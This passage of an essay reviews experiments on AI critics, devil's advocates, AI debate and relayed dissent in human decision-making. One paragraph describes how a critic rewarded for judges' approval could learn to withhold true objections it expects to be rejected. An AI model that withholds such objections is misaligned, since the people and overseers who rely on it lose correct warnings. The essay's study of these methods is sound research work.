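Kohli's experiment can't measure this kind of overlap, because it defines the most common human answer as correct. If the people and the models all made the same mistake about a pair of sentences, the models' answer would count as correct. The experiment does show that models share tendencies that people lack. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer to only 16.5% of the items. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent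 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate is rough because it uses the overall distribution of answers instead of following individual people.

Models may therefore catch some errors that people miss, and people may catch some that models miss. But to test directly whether they share mistakes, researchers need errors that can be established without human opinion, for example by running a program, checking a formal proof or repeating an experiment. They could then compare how often a critic finds the errors that human reviewers caught with how often it finds those they missed. If the second rate were much lower, the critic would share people's blind spots, even if it did well overall.

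A critic that learned its methods from people may be able to overturn a conclusion they accept, because people often break their own rules and the critic can apply those rules more consistently or to more cases. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath seems to have worked this way, applying mathematicians' own standards to problems that experts had approved. Many human errors also come from haste or tiredness, and there is no reason to expect a model to share those errors.

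Human writing also contains a lot of disagreement. The training text from which the model learned to count visits as customers probably includes statisticians' warnings against doing so. The model may approve the analyst's report when asked a plain question but raise the warning when told to attack her assumptions. This is one of the better reasons for assigning a critic a side, and Agarwal recovered a wrongly dismissed security flaw this way. Someone would still need to check the critic's other objections.

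The main argument against this is that training on human approval may penalize the objections that people most need to hear. The critic's reward depends on whether judges accept an objection, not on whether it is true. If the penalty for a rejected objection equals the reward for an accepted one, the critic does better on average by staying silent whenever fewer than half of the judges would accept its objection, even if it is certain of being right. When nearly everyone endorses a conclusion, far fewer than half may accept an objection to it. A critic that can predict what judges will reject could therefore learn not to mention a shared mistake it detects. Rewards based on tests or proofs avoid this problem, but many important conclusions can't be tested so easily.

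It is also difficult to recognise when the critic is right. Mahmud's 12 circuit reviewers all disagreed with an answer key that turned out to be faulty, but Agarwal's ten reviewers all reported a flaw that didn't exist. Counting the models that agreed would not have distinguished the two cases.

A critic trained on human text is therefore most likely to overturn a conclusion that violates a standard people already accept. If the standard is wrong, the critic may need evidence that nobody has written down yet. The analyst could get some by repeatedly splitting her customers into two random groups and showing both groups the same page. Any difference between the groups would be due to chance. If she used her method on these groups and got significant results much more often than she should, she would know that something was wrong with it, even if every colleague and model had approved it.

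## Do people correct more mistakes when an AI argues against them?

When everyone in a group accepts the same mistake, an AI objector may be the only one to question it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding one would help groups make better use of another AI system's help in predicting risks, since groups don't always use such help well. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes the outcome as positive "under the right conditions", with teams examining the information more carefully.

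A devil's advocate in a group that receives an AI's recommendation can attack either the majority's opinion or the recommendation. These are the same when the majority follows the recommendation. If the majority has rejected it and there are only two options, attacking the majority means defending the AI, while attacking the recommendation gives the majority another reason to ignore it. An advocate that always attacks the recommendation can therefore help a group that trusts the AI too much, but it harms one that trusts the AI too little. If the recommendation is right in 80 of 100 cases, the advocate also attacks good advice 80 times.

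### A devil's advocate in a hiring decision

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden-profile task like the pilot-selection problem Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave to students. In each of 138 online groups, three strangers chose one of three candidates for a professorship. Candidate A had four exceptional attributes and the others had three each, but every member saw only part of the list, and each member's part favoured a different candidate. A group succeeded if all three members voted for A.

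A third of the groups talked without help. In the rest, GPT-5 followed the chat and could send a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message. In some of these groups the members shared one AI facilitator, and in others each member had a private one. The model was more likely to play devil's advocate when the members agreed quickly and nobody objected. In those messages, it named the group's favourite candidate, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for the rival in under 75 words. Its only information about the candidates came from what the members had written, so it could argue against an agreement on A as easily as one on B or C.

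Of the 46 groups without help, 15 succeeded (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high with a facilitator, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.6.

No group received only the devil's advocate messages, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. The messages reached 76% of participants with the shared facilitator and 56% with the private one, but groups in the two conditions succeeded equally often. This gives no sign of a large effect, though the conditions also differed in other ways.

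A group counted as a failure if two members voted for A and one for B, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to join a correct majority. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they wrote almost 60% more messages expressing agreement. That would be an odd effect for a devil's advocate, and the summaries seem a likelier cause. Groups with the shared facilitator also revealed an average of 2.3 of the scattered facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without help.

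Participants in all three conditions gave similar ratings of their mental effort and of how well the discussion had gone. Those with the shared facilitator rated their facilitator higher than those with private facilitators did on seven of eight questions. On the eighth, which asked whether the facilitator had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

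### A lone opponent

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that argued against right answers as well as wrong ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a series of claims about COVID-19 was true or false, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

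In the consultancy sessions, a single GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. The researchers gave it sources to cite for either side. The next table covers all 448 of these sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with the judge | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Opposed the judge | 140 | 49.3% |
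| Wrong | Agreed with the judge | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Opposed the judge | 83 | 74.7% |

When an AI consultant was assigned to argue against judges' answers, the judges corrected about three quarters of the wrong answers it opposed but also abandoned about half of the right ones. Because 62 wrong answers became right and 71 right answers became wrong, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

At these rates, a lone opponent improves accuracy only if more than about 40% of the first answers are wrong. If 10 answers in 100 were wrong, the opponent would lead people to correct seven or eight of them and abandon about 46 of the 90 right ones. The actual loss might be smaller, because people are probably surer of their answers when most of them are right. Across all consultancy sessions, judges who had been highly confident abandoned 27% of their right answers, compared with 41% for judges with low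 confidence.

An opponent that objects only to answers it judges wrong could do much better. Suppose it objected to 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, like the ordinary critic in the first section. If judges responded to its objections as they did to the consultant's, they would correct about 19 of 37 wrong answers and switch about 3 of 63 right answers to wrong ones. This invented example shows how much harm comes from requiring an opponent to argue against right answers.

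Holding mainstream views did not protect judges from a bad argument about a specific claim. When the consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 60% of sessions and sceptical judges in 39%. Consultancy could also make people more confident in their mistakes. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20% after consultancy, compared with 10% after a debate.

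### Hearing both sides

In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated, each arguing for a different answer. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in these debates, while across all the consultancy sessions it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges abandoning fewer right answers, not from their correcting more mistakes. Among mainstream judges, where the advantage was largest, judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under either method. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

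In a debate, a judge hears one argument against her first answer and one for it. The debater defending her answer can reply to the objection if the answer is right, but helps keep her from correcting it if it is wrong.

| What the judge heard | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| A lone consultant opposing her answer | 78% | 61% |
| A debate | 43% | 13% |

The debate figures are calculated from the published results. They imply that debate would also lower accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were wrong. An analyst whose reports are usually sound might therefore do better without a debate about each one, unless she could resist false arguments better than these judges did.

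In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Each of the 507 participants judged one question, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

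In the main debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) afterwards. With a lone consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate judges started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answers could have produced part of the gain.

Combining the judges' answers helped more than discussion did. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, two models joined the discussion, each told to argue for a different answer. The human participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

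The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It may also have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, which fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed. When the researchers instructed the models to start from a true or a false general belief, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly.

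The comparison with people is also uneven because most of the commercial models started at about 85% accuracy or higher, so they had more than five right answers to lose for each wrong one they could correct. If Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges had started at 85% and changed their answers at the rates observed, they would also have lost about five points. The models may have gained less partly because they had fewer mistakes to correct. Rahman and colleagues also found that AI judges can do well after a debate, with models that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reaching 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

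### Objections to a design

For the many decisions that have no answer key, researchers tend to measure how much people reconsider. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an experiment in which 45 design students planned a redesign of a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first attempt, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 read steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent instructed to be adversarial. The researchers then asked all 45 to work on their plans again.

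| Average per student | Own review | Written steps | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students edited more with the agent than in an unguided review, but written steps taken from the agent's instructions led to almost as much editing. Students who used the agent and those who used the steps also reported the same amount of reconsideration. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to think about other people's objections, whoever raises them. The agent's main advantage was that its objections were specific. For example, it warned that residents might feel ignored if the site merged their reports, and one student changed the plan so that each resident's name would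 appear on the merged report.

These measures can't show whether the designs improved. One student deleted two features after the agent warned that giving active users more attention could turn the site into a popularity contest. The deletion may have removed a real fault or a good idea. The students' own ratings of how well they had met the design goal did not differ significantly between the groups.

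The students attached 125 labels to the agent's objections, of which 50% were "useful" and 26% "not useful". Eleven of the 15 students also marked some of their ideas as closed to further criticism, including ideas for using AI on the site. This let them ignore objections they considered weak, but it may also have protected mistaken ideas they liked. Most said they enjoyed working with the agent, though one felt discouraged because it had criticised every part of the plan.

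### Objections relayed from a colleague

An AI objector can also relay an objection that a member of the group is afraid to make. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* compares this with an AI that generates its own objections. In each of 24 Korean groups, three "seniors" and one "junior" chose an employee to promote and, in a separate task, a supplier. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the juniors reasons to prefer a bold one. They also told the juniors that part of their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

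Each group completed one task without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the model posted its own counterargument after about every eight messages. In the other 12, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own view. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they could not tell the junior's objections from the model's own. The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7.

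| Juniors' average rating | No AI | Invented objections only | Invented and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's invented objections made the juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied. One junior said the AI's disagreement meant they were no longer the only one who stood out. The relay was supposed to protect the juniors further, but they felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than with no AI. The seniors' ratings hardly changed.

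Some juniors had expected their opinion to count for more when it came from the AI, but the group ignored it. A senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nobody in the group had to take it personally when the seniors dismissed an objection the AI had invented, but a junior who saw them dismiss her relayed opinion could not defend it as hers without giving up her anonymity.

But the relay changed the timing and wording of the objection as well as its apparent speaker. The junior had to follow the discussion while writing private messages, then wait for the AI's next turn. The model softened the objection by first expressing sympathy with the majority and then raising the point gently, often as a question. One junior complained that it had made the idea too formal. The seniors might also have ignored a person who raised the point that late and in those words.

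The results for each kind of AI support also depend on only 12 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 12 groups that heard invented objections. It gives the same average safety rating for juniors with the AI (4.08), so it seems to describe the same sessions. Those juniors averaged 3.67 without AI. If the sessions are the same, the juniors in the relay groups must have averaged about 4.8 without AI, so their drop to 3.17 was larger than the table suggests.

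Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show which kind of objection led to better decisions. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The groups that heard invented objections were more satisfied with their decisions, but this may have been because their discussions were friendlier.

The junior's objection was also less authentic than a real colleague's would be, because the researchers had supplied the reasons for it. But it belonged to someone in the group, who could have explained it or answered questions. The relay hid that person, which removed one of the main advantages of a human dissenter.

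### Do people respond differently if they think the AI means it?

Nemeth's experiments suggest that an objection loses force when listeners know it was assigned. To test this with an AI, researchers would have to show two groups the same objection, telling one group that the model had judged the work for itself and the other that it had been told to object. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so they don't show whether the effect carries over to AI.

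These studies show that people can respond strongly to objections they have reason to think are assigned or artificial. The design students knew that an AI had generated the criticisms and still made changes because of them. People who judged debates could see that the two sides contradicted each other, so at least one was defending a false answer, but their accuracy still improved. The AI didn't have to be sincere to have these effects, though a sincere one might have influenced people more.

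The seniors who ignored the relayed objections may have discounted them because they came from a machine, rather than because someone had told the machine to disagree. Telling them that the AI "really" disagreed might not have changed their minds, while telling them that a colleague disagreed might have, but would have exposed the junior.

Responding more strongly to objections that seem sincere would not always be an improvement. Rahman and colleagues' judges gave up half of their right answers when a lone consultant argued against them. They might have given up more if they had believed that the consultant had examined the evidence and reached its own conclusion.
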